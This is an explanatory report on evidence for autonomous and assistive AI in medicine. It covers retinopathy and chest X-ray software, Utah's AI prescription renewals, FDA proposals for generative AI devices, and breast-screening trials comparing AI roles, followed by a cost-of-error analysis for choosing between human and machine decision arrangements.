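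*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes, but no known history of retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. The staff who photographed their eyes had no experience of doing so and received four hours of training. A specialist reading centre at the University of Wisconsin provided the reference diagnoses, using more detailed images than the software had.

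The software caught 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, a specificity of 89.5%. Adjusted for the trial's deliberate recruitment of people at higher risk, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The software produced a result for 96% of the people whose eyes the reading centre could judge.

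These figures are usable partly because the software's scope is narrow. The FDA's authorisation excluded people who were pregnant, had persistent vision loss or had already received certain eye treatments. The software has no middle band of uncertain scores to defer on, but patients whose photographs are too poor for a result still go to a specialist.

An eye doctor examines everyone the software flags, so the 65 false alarms in the trial meant an extra visit to a doctor who could correct the error. Nobody re-examines the people it clears until the next screening. The software missed disease in 25 of the 581 people it cleared in the trial, or about 4%. The disease usually progresses over years, so a missed case is less dangerous if the patient comes back after 12 months.

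Missed cases also have to be weighed against the disease that goes undetected in people who are never examined. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their regular clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Software that misses 13% of cases can therefore find far more disease than specialists do when most patients never see a specialist. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the AI examinations saved anyone's sight.

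### Normal chest X-rays

The Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds with high confidence that nothing is abnormal. All other X-rays go to a radiologist, so the software never reports an abnormality on its own. At each hospital, Oxipit first runs the software on past X-rays to see how many it could report without a radiologist, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets reports go out unchecked.

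In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran the ChestLink software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals and used specialist chest radiologists' readings as the reference. Of the 1,100 patients whose X-rays were abnormal, the software passed 99.1% to a radiologist. The hospitals' radiologists had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays in their original reports, although some of what they left out was probably minor or already known.

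Because of that caution, the software would have saved little work. It would have cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. It would also have cleared 10 abnormal ones, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, though only one of the 10 patients had a finding that the study classed as critical. Nearly three-quarters of these hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray. At a clinic that mostly sees healthy people, the software could clear a larger share of X-rays, and a smaller share of its clearances would be wrong.

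### Prescriptions in Utah

Both of those systems act alone only when they clear someone, but in Utah, AI has begun to decide on treatment. The state runs a regulatory sandbox, in which it relaxes certain rules for a company for a limited time and monitors the results. Its agreement with Doctronic, announced in January 2026, allows software to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The agreement excludes injections and controlled substances, such as strong painkillers and stimulants for attention disorders. Patients answer questions about their health, and the software renews the prescription or refers them to a doctor.

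The agreement required physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the software. By the rule for samples above, 250 reviews without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%, which helps rule out common mistakes but does little to rule out rare, dangerous ones.

The company's initial evidence was also indirect. In its own comparison of 500 urgent-care visits, the software's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Agreement with a clinician doesn't show that the patient had a good outcome, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

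Two later pilots have similar limits. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) describes an acne service from Nolla Health that chooses from a fixed list of topical treatments and refers uncertain cases to physicians. August AI's service renews prescriptions and is meant to detect when a person needs to step in. Mesko broadly supports such experiments but, in October 2026, reported no results from either one. He wants prospective studies that measure prescribing errors, drug interactions and harm, and expects these to take years.

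John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected to Utah's autonomous prescribing in an opinion article for The Salt Lake Tribune. He asked who answers for a wrong prescription: the developer, the clinic, or a physician who never took part in the decision. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that Whyte also argued physicians need to know that somebody has rigorously evaluated a system before it enters patient care. Utah's approach partly reverses that order, since it collects much of the evidence from patients already using the service.

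By Liu and Liu's definitions, the medical examples so far fall on either side of the line between A2 and A3:

| System | Action | Level | Who handles the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, the Kenyan clinics' assistant | Suggests a diagnosis or treatment | A1 | The clinical officer decides every case |
| LumineticsCore | Clears a patient for a year | A3 | Eye specialists |
| ChestLink | Issues a normal report | A3 | Radiologists |
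| Doctronic, if a physician approves each renewal first | Renews a prescription | A2 | Physicians |
| Doctronic, without that approval | Renews a prescription | A3 | Physicians |
| Nolla Health's acne service, without approval of each prescription | Prescribes a topical treatment | A3 | Physicians |

None of them is at A4, because none may widen its own task or manage a patient's care over time.

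### Generative AI and the FDA

LumineticsCore gives one of a few fixed answers, so a trial could summarise its errors in two numbers. Generative AI, which includes language models, is much harder to test because its output is open-ended and can differ each time. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

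The FDA has given a few generative products, including tools that draft radiology reports, a "breakthrough" status meant to speed up their development and review. It also runs a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts participants from advance authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. Many other firms stick to administrative tools that don't need authorisation, and a lawyer told MedTech Dive that no one really wants to go first.

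On August 18, 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. It sorts them by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, and by how active the software is. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. These range from giving a health risk score to prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The activity axis resembles Liu and Liu's scale, but "supervision" is vaguer than approval of each case. A renewal service whose physicians review a sample of prescriptions afterwards might count as supervised on the FDA's axis, although it is at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale.

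The paper suggests a "competency-based approach" to testing, loosely modelled on doctors' training, exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. A device would first go through benchmarking, a set of reusable tests of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. Clinical confirmation would follow, and could involve running the device on past patients' records, running it in the background of a real clinic without affecting care, testing it with actors playing patients, or a prospective study. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device makers, notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

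Lenz also thinks the two stages are essentially familiar engineering checks under new names, and that the paper skips an earlier problem. A maker needs to define acceptable performance before testing for it, and nobody has explained how to do that for a device whose outputs vary. Doctors can revise a list of possible diagnoses as they learn more, and Digital Health Insights raises the question of whether software should get the same leeway or must be right the first time.

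Physicians' groups are wary of comparing AI with doctors. In November 2026, the AMA adopted a policy that AI can't hold a physician's licence. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, it explains the policy and distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. AMA delegates had already voted at their June meeting to keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The AMA also supports FDA oversight in proportion to risk. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that other provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best able to evaluate their own products.

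Lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the FDA authorises products while the states license the people who practise medicine, and software that diagnoses and prescribes is a product that does some of what those people do. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports this concern, as well as concern about confusion between regulators. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explicitly doesn't address whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Lenz thinks that the checks before sale fit existing law but that the monitoring may not.

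The FDA's discussion paper is not binding. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it doesn't settle which kinds of software count as medical devices, or how its risk levels would fit the FDA's three existing device classes. The law firm warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA published an earlier paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later. More than 500 comments had arrived by early November, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

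Trading testing for monitoring also works only if someone does the monitoring. When the FDA asked earlier how to track AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that vendors should keep their products working well after sale, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

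## What happened when all four roles were tried in breast screening?

Breast screening is a good place to compare the four roles because researchers have tried each of them on the same task, in studies covering more than 650,000 women in total. The studies used different software and designs, so their results aren't perfectly comparable.

### Recalls and interval cancers

After double reading, a scan that either radiologist finds suspicious goes to a consensus discussion on whether to recall the woman for more images, an ultrasound or a biopsy. In a large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), doctors recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women, took biopsies from 10 and found cancer in 6, so most recalls were false alarms.

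Missed cancers are harder to count because nobody does further tests on women whose scans look normal. They show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. The radiologist Kristina Lång explains in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that these tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers.

Counting interval cancers takes years, so most studies instead report the detection rate, the number of cancers found at screening. This can mislead because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding small tumours that would never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. If interval cancers also fall, some of the extra detections were probably cancers that would soon have caused symptoms.

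Better reading of mammograms can't prevent all interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* covers cases from a Swiss programme. Radiologists who re-read the earlier scans judged that screening had potentially missed 31% of these cancers. They still saw nothing abnormal on the scans for the other 69%.

### Assistant: one reader or two

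MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Lång, is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned women to AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Of 105,934 women, half had standard double reading and half had AI-supported screening, in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, so it acted as an assistant as well as determining how many of them read each scan.

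With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and screening found 29% more cancers. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading. The researchers defined "no worse" in advance as a rise in interval cancers of no more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The 12% cut in AusDoc's headline could easily be chance.

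Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 93.

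Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the rest would probably have shown up at the next screening round, and others may be overdiagnosis. More encouragingly, the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though the trial didn't formally test these differences.

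The software sorted the scans and marked them, so MASAI can't show which helped more. The trial also provides little evidence about leaving scans unread by radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every scan. According to AJMC, the researchers also make this point and say that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

### Auditor: the safety net

The German study, PRAIM, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites from 2021 to 2023. Its software, from the Berlin company Vara, acted as an assistant by tagging the least suspicious scans as "normal" before anyone read them. It also acted as an auditor. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, the "safety net" alert mentioned earlier outlined the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change the verdict or keep it.

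Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software rated 3,959 scans as suspicious enough for the safety net. It showed radiologists alerts for 2,233 of them, and they accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because the second radiologist could have flagged some of the same scans. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

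Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Much of the increase came from DCIS, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Radiologists found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group. For invasive cancer, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

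These comparisons are weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI. The software showed its "normal" tags in the list of scans waiting for a reader, and some radiologists read the tagged scans with the AI, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because the old software had a zoom function that the new one lacked at first, and because notes from two different programs didn't display well together at consensus meetings. As a result, the control group had a larger share of difficult scans, and some radiologists reading them knew that the AI had not tagged them as normal.

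Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and how the AI had tagged them. Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. Afterwards, the AI group had slightly fewer recalls than the control group, 37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000. The difference was only 0.8% in a check where no effect should have appeared, which supports the method, but no correction can account for unrecorded reasons why a scan ended up in one group. Vara also paid for the study and helped design it and write it up.

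PRAIM therefore can't show how many of the extra cancers radiologists found because of the AI, or how much the safety net contributed compared with the tags. The 204 cancers are better evidence, because each one followed a specific alert.

The Scottish GEMINI study tested AI only as an auditor, after both radiologists had finished. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran the software on the scans of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Staff reviewed a scan again when the software recommended a recall and the radiologists had not. They did this 1,345 times, which led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found. Recalls rose by 11.3%.

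GEMINI's software raised about 122 alerts for each cancer it caught, compared with 11 in PRAIM. The main reason is probably its lower threshold, since it raised an alert for 12% of all women, while PRAIM's safety net covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. About 90% of the extra reviews in GEMINI took a minute or less, though. Staff had already discussed four of the 11 cancers caught in GEMINI and decided against a recall, so this auditor caught errors by the panel as well as by individual readers.

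An alert can also lead to a different test, which helps when a tumour doesn't show on the mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in women with clear mammograms whom AI had rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among the others.

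### Partner: a second or third reader

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared several panels using the same women. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system read the scans of 55,581 women independently. A flag from any of the three sent the scan to a consensus discussion between two radiologists. The researchers could then work out what would have happened if only some of the three had read it:

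| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI found 4% more cancers (confidence interval 0% to 9%) with 4% fewer recalls. It sent 21% more scans to discussion but saved one radiologist reading per woman. Keeping both radiologists and adding AI found eight more cancers than replacing one, but it led to 1,030 more discussions and still required a second radiologist to read every woman's scans.

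The consensus discussion filtered out most of the AI's false alarms, but it may also have dismissed some cancers. Radiologists in the discussion knew when two colleagues had already seen nothing wrong, and Dembrower and colleagues suspect that this made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flag. In a programme where AI replaced a reader, only one colleague would have cleared the scan, so the discussion might go differently.

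Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested the larger panel on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI added 10, an increase of 9.5%. Discussions rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, or about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each extra cancer found. If the AI had replaced one radiologist, the panel would have found about 110 cancers with 704 recalls.

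The AI and the radiologists missed different tumours. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. The numbers are small, and Lehnen and colleagues point out that MASAI, which used nearly the same software, found more cancers of both the slower and the more aggressive types.

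MASAI's radiologists saw the software's output as they read, which Lehnen and colleagues describe as a deliberate "beneficial bias". Low scores were meant to reduce false alarms, and high scores to reduce missed cancers. The same influence could do harm if the AI gave an aggressive tumour a low score. An AI used as an independent partner avoids that risk.

A study of Google's software in England showed how much an AI partner's results depend on its threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran the software on old scans from 115,973 women. It caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers but marked the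 exact spot in only about 58% of them. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%, but sent 60% more scans to arbitration.

The researchers then ran the software in the background at 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care. After two weeks it was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the thresholds using scans from about eight years earlier. Since then the services had bought newer machines and the radiologists had begun recalling women less often.

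The software still ranked scans well from least to most suspicious, so a higher threshold could fix much of the problem. With the higher threshold, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Kelly and colleagues had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, whose rate was now 4.7% at both services, so only one service met the target. An institution that had bought the software because of the first study, and used that study's thresholds, could have overloaded its consensus meetings within days.

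A larger trial of this role is under way in the UK. It will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

### Autonomous judge: scans that nobody reads

In the last row of the ScreenTrustCAD table, the AI is close to an autonomous judge. Radiologists would have discussed the scans it flagged, but nobody would have looked at the 94% it cleared. The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and led to 47% fewer recalls. It missed cancers in 23 women whom a radiologist had flagged, while the two radiologists missed cancers in 19 women whom only the AI had flagged. The study may exaggerate the fall in recalls, because the people discussing the scans knew what the human readers had thought.

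A Spanish trial, AITIC, tested a more cautious form of deferral. The software labelled low-risk scans as normal by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the others, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The trial included 31,301 women, according to France's Institut national du cancer, and compared this approach with ordinary double reading of the same women's scans. With the AI approach, two-thirds of scans needed no radiologist. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by almost as much, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

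In September 2026, Vara received the first European certification for software that reports a mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The certificate covers organised screening only, and at least one radiologist must read every scan that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. MedTech Dive reports that the software is certified as Class IIb, the category for devices of medium to high risk. Screening programmes can use it this way only if national guidelines allow it, and Vara doesn't expect any programme to switch immediately.

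Vara credits the certification largely to a monitoring system, ATMON, which sets a threshold for each site and tracks changes in mammography machines, faults, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every scan. Such a system might well have detected the problem in London within days. It would take much longer to detect missed cancers, because most would surface only as interval cancers. The signals Vara lists don't include a radiologist re-reading a random sample of the cleared scans.

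The main objection is that PRAIM, the study Vara cites in support, tested AI-supported double reading, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out. Radiologists read every scan, including those the software had tagged as normal.

In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% less reading.

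That calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study, even though the easy ones would be gone. It also assumes two readers for those scans, while the certificate requires only one. For scans already tagged as normal, it counts only the cancers that radiologists found. They read those scans in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for scans without a tag or an alert. If they trusted the tag too much, the true number of cancers in the tagged scans is higher.

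Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. According to The Next Web, that duty doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table shows how each arrangement changed the results compared with double reading without AI:

| Role | Study | How it compared them | Cancers found | Recalls | Radiologists' work |
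|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with triage | MASAI | Women assigned at random | +29% | No clear change | 44% less reading |
| Assistant and auditor | PRAIM | Radiologists chose when to use AI | +18% | No clear change | Two still read every scan |
| Auditor after both readers | GEMINI | Extra check on the same women | +10% | +11% | About 6% more |
| Partner replacing a reader | ScreenTrustCAD | Same women | +4% | −4% | Half the first readings, 21% more discussions |
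| Partner as third reader | ScreenTrustCAD | Same women | +8% | +5% | 46% more discussions |
| Partner as third reader | Lehnen and colleagues | Same women | +10% | +22% | 61% more discussions |
| Autonomous judge of low-risk scans | AITIC | Same women | +15% | About +15% | Two-thirds of scans unread |
| Autonomous judge of every scan it clears | ScreenTrustCAD | Same women | −2% | −47% | No first readings, 23% fewer discussions |

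Each result depends partly on the threshold somebody chose, so the rows can't be used to rank the roles. For example, Dembrower and colleagues set theirs so that one radiologist and the AI would find about 2% more cancers than two radiologists.

In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 26 studies published up to the end of 2025. They conclude that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. Software working alone caught 73.3% of cancers on average at a specificity of 92.4%, and accuracy varied so much between studies that they advise every programme to test the software locally first. They also suspect that studies without random assignment exaggerate the gains. This isn't well supported for detection, since those studies found 22% more cancers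 on average and the randomised MASAI trial found 29% more.

The review describes results on interval cancers and deaths as still awaited. MASAI's final results, published in January 2026, now provide interval-cancer data for AI that decides whether one or two radiologists read a scan. They don't show whether AI can safely clear scans on its own, because a radiologist read every scan in that trial. AITIC, also published after the review's cut-off date, tested a workflow in which AI cleared scans without a radiologist. But every woman's scan also went through ordinary double reading, so there is no separate group whose interval cancers could show the effect of leaving scans unread.

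## How does the cost of error decide between the roles?

The screening studies counted cancers found and women recalled, but those counts are not enough to determine which arrangement is best, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall do different amounts of harm. To compare roles, an institution has to put both errors on one scale. Opposite arrangements can then be best in two fields, even if the software and the experts are equally accurate in both.

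### The threshold rule

Take a case in which the condition is present with probability p. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss (a "false negative") and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive"), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Clearing the case is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

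flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, has an example in which lending to a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. By the rule, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of defaulting is above one in six. In a second example, on card fraud, the cost depends on the size of the payment, so the threshold does too. If wrongly blocking a payment costs $5, a bank should block a $20 payment when the chance of fraud is above 20%, and a $2,000 payment when it is above 0.25%.

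*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a standard reference for such decisions, also shows how to avoid cost tables that make no economic sense. Such tables are easy to write by accident, for example by counting the same lost interest both as a cost of refusing a good borrower and as a gain from accepting one.

The same reasoning can choose between a person and a machine. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing their expected values on tasks such as noticing that equipment has failed. The comparison needs the miss and false alarm rates of both, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often failures happen. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per case is

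b × m × C_FN + (1 − b) × f × C_FP

where b is the share of cases with the condition, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate.

How common failures are can determine whether a machine or a person is the better choice. For example, a machine might miss 5% of failures and raise false alarms in 10% of normal cases, while a person misses 20% and raises false alarms in 2%. If one case in 100 is a failure, the machine is better only when a miss is more than about 53 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one case in ten is a failure, the machine is better when a miss is more than about five times as harmful.

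### One example with two sets of costs

The panel section described an expert who catches 80% of true cases and an AI that catches 85%. Each correctly clears 95% of the other cases, and their errors are independent. The table shows the errors each arrangement makes on 10,000 cases, of which 100 are true. It also shows the total cost of those errors, first when a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1, then when a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10.

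| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Total, miss 100, false alarm 1 | Total, miss 1, false alarm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 20 | 495 | 2,495 | 4,970 |
| AI alone | 15 | 495 | 1,995 | 4,965 |
| Partner, either flags | 3 | 965 | 1,265 | 9,656 |
| Partner, both flag | 32 | 25 | 3,225 | 280 |
| Partner, second expert if they disagree | 8.8 | 72 | 952 | 727 |
| Auditor of cleared cases | 11.5 | 542 | 1,692 | 5,432 |
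| Nobody reads anything, all cleared | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 100 |

(The totals use unrounded error counts.)

The auditor row assumes that the expert accepts half of the correct alerts and a tenth of the wrong ones. The AI disagrees with the expert on 17 of the 20 cases the expert missed and on 470 of the cases the expert rightly cleared. The audit therefore removes 8.5 misses and adds 47 false alarms.

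"Either flags" costs much less than "both flag" at the first set of costs and far more at the second. The threshold rule explains why. The chance that a case is a true one is 73% when both judges flag it, 3.5% when only the AI does, 2.5% when only the expert does, and 0.03% when neither does. At the first set of costs the threshold is about 1%, so a flag from either judge is enough. At the second it is 91%, so even two flags are not enough, and clearing everyone, at a cost of 100, beats every other arrangement in the last column. Flagging would become worthwhile if a second expert also had to agree, because the three together would flag 54 true cases and about one false one, for a total cost of 58.

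An auditor can also check the wrong cases. One that checks cleared cases can only add flags, so it makes the expert's result worse at the second set of costs. If it checked flagged cases instead, with the same acceptance rates, the total would be 2,620.

An institution doesn't need an exact cost ratio to use such a table. Among the first four rows, "both flag" has the lowest total if a miss costs less than about 28 times as much as a false alarm, "either flags" has the lowest above about 39 times, and AI alone is best in between. Sending disagreements to a second expert beats all four if the ratio is anywhere from about 2 to 154. A hospital that knew only that a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm could therefore choose the second expert, as long as expert time cost nothing and errors were independent. Errors are seldom independent, and with the correlation of 0.5 from the panel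 section, the "either flags" total at the first set of costs rises from 1,265 to about 1,744.

### Why the assistant has no row

The table has no row for an assistant because the total would depend on what the expert does when the AI disagrees. If the expert always sided with whichever was right, 3 misses and 25 false alarms would remain, for a total of 325 at the first set of costs. An expert who always sided with the wrong one would make 32 misses and 965 false alarms, for a total of 4,165. We can't tell where in that range an assisted expert would fall from how accurate the expert and the AI are on their own.

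Reliance also has to be measured separately for flags and clearances. An expert who follows the AI's flags but ignores its clearances is in effect using the "either flags" rule, with a total of 1,265, while one who follows its clearances but ignores its flags is using the "both flag" rule, with a total of 3,225.

Berger and colleagues found average rates of 34% for adopting correct opposing advice and 80% for rejecting wrong opposing advice. If the expert matched those rates, the assistant's total would be about 2,090, which is better than the expert alone and slightly worse than the AI alone. A hospital's own doctors could be well above or below those averages.

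### The expert's time

The comparison so far has treated expert readings as free, but "either flags" needs an expert to read 10,000 cases and AI alone needs none. At the first set of costs, "either flags" reduces the cost of errors by 730 compared with AI alone, so AI alone becomes cheaper once a reading costs more than 0.073, or about 7% of the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $200, that is about $15 per reading. Sending disagreements to a second expert adds about 970 readings but prevents more errors, so it remains cheaper than AI alone until a reading costs 0.095. With correlated errors, "either flags" loses its advantage over AI alone at 0.025.

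Time matters less under "both flag" because the expert's view can change the outcome only for the 580 cases the AI has flagged, so nobody has to read the other 9,420. The drawback is that an expert who sees only flagged cases knows that the AI flagged them.

The same comparison works one case at a time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that extracts figures from financial documents. If a figure is right with probability q, an error costs L, a check costs c, and the reviewer still leaves an error with probability r, then checking pays only when

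q < 1 − r − c/L

If the software is 97% sure of a figure and reviewers leave 1% of figures wrong, a check is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 50 times as much as the check. Because errors cost more in some fields than in others, no single confidence level can suit every field on a form. This calculation ignores queues and assumes that the reviewer's remaining error rate is known. If a careless reviewer would leave more errors than the software in every case, checking is a waste of money.

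Experts are often scarce as well as expensive. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if an institution can review only k cases, it should choose those with the largest expected saving, which is the chance of an error times its cost, minus the cost of review. A case with a 2% chance of a 500-point error should therefore be reviewed before one with a 10% chance of a 20-point error. Each additional review saves less than the one before. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to deferral, choosing the two score thresholds that give the best result for each possible review budget.

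### Finding the cost ratio

Any system that gives yes-or-no answers behaves as if it had a cost ratio, even if nobody chose one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) worked out the ratios implied by language models' advice on whether patients should go to an emergency department. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The written cases came from an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. The other models they tried caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

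All the models were very good at ranking patients by urgency, so Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the gap to an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. They couldn't rerun the service itself, but when they told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind it, that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies caught rose by about half without increasing unnecessary referrals. A lower threshold alone would normally have increased both emergencies caught and unnecessary referrals, so the service probably had other faults too. The implied ratio of harm between a miss and a false alarm also varied between models, and between settings of the same model, so a hospital could change its policy on missed emergencies by updating its software.

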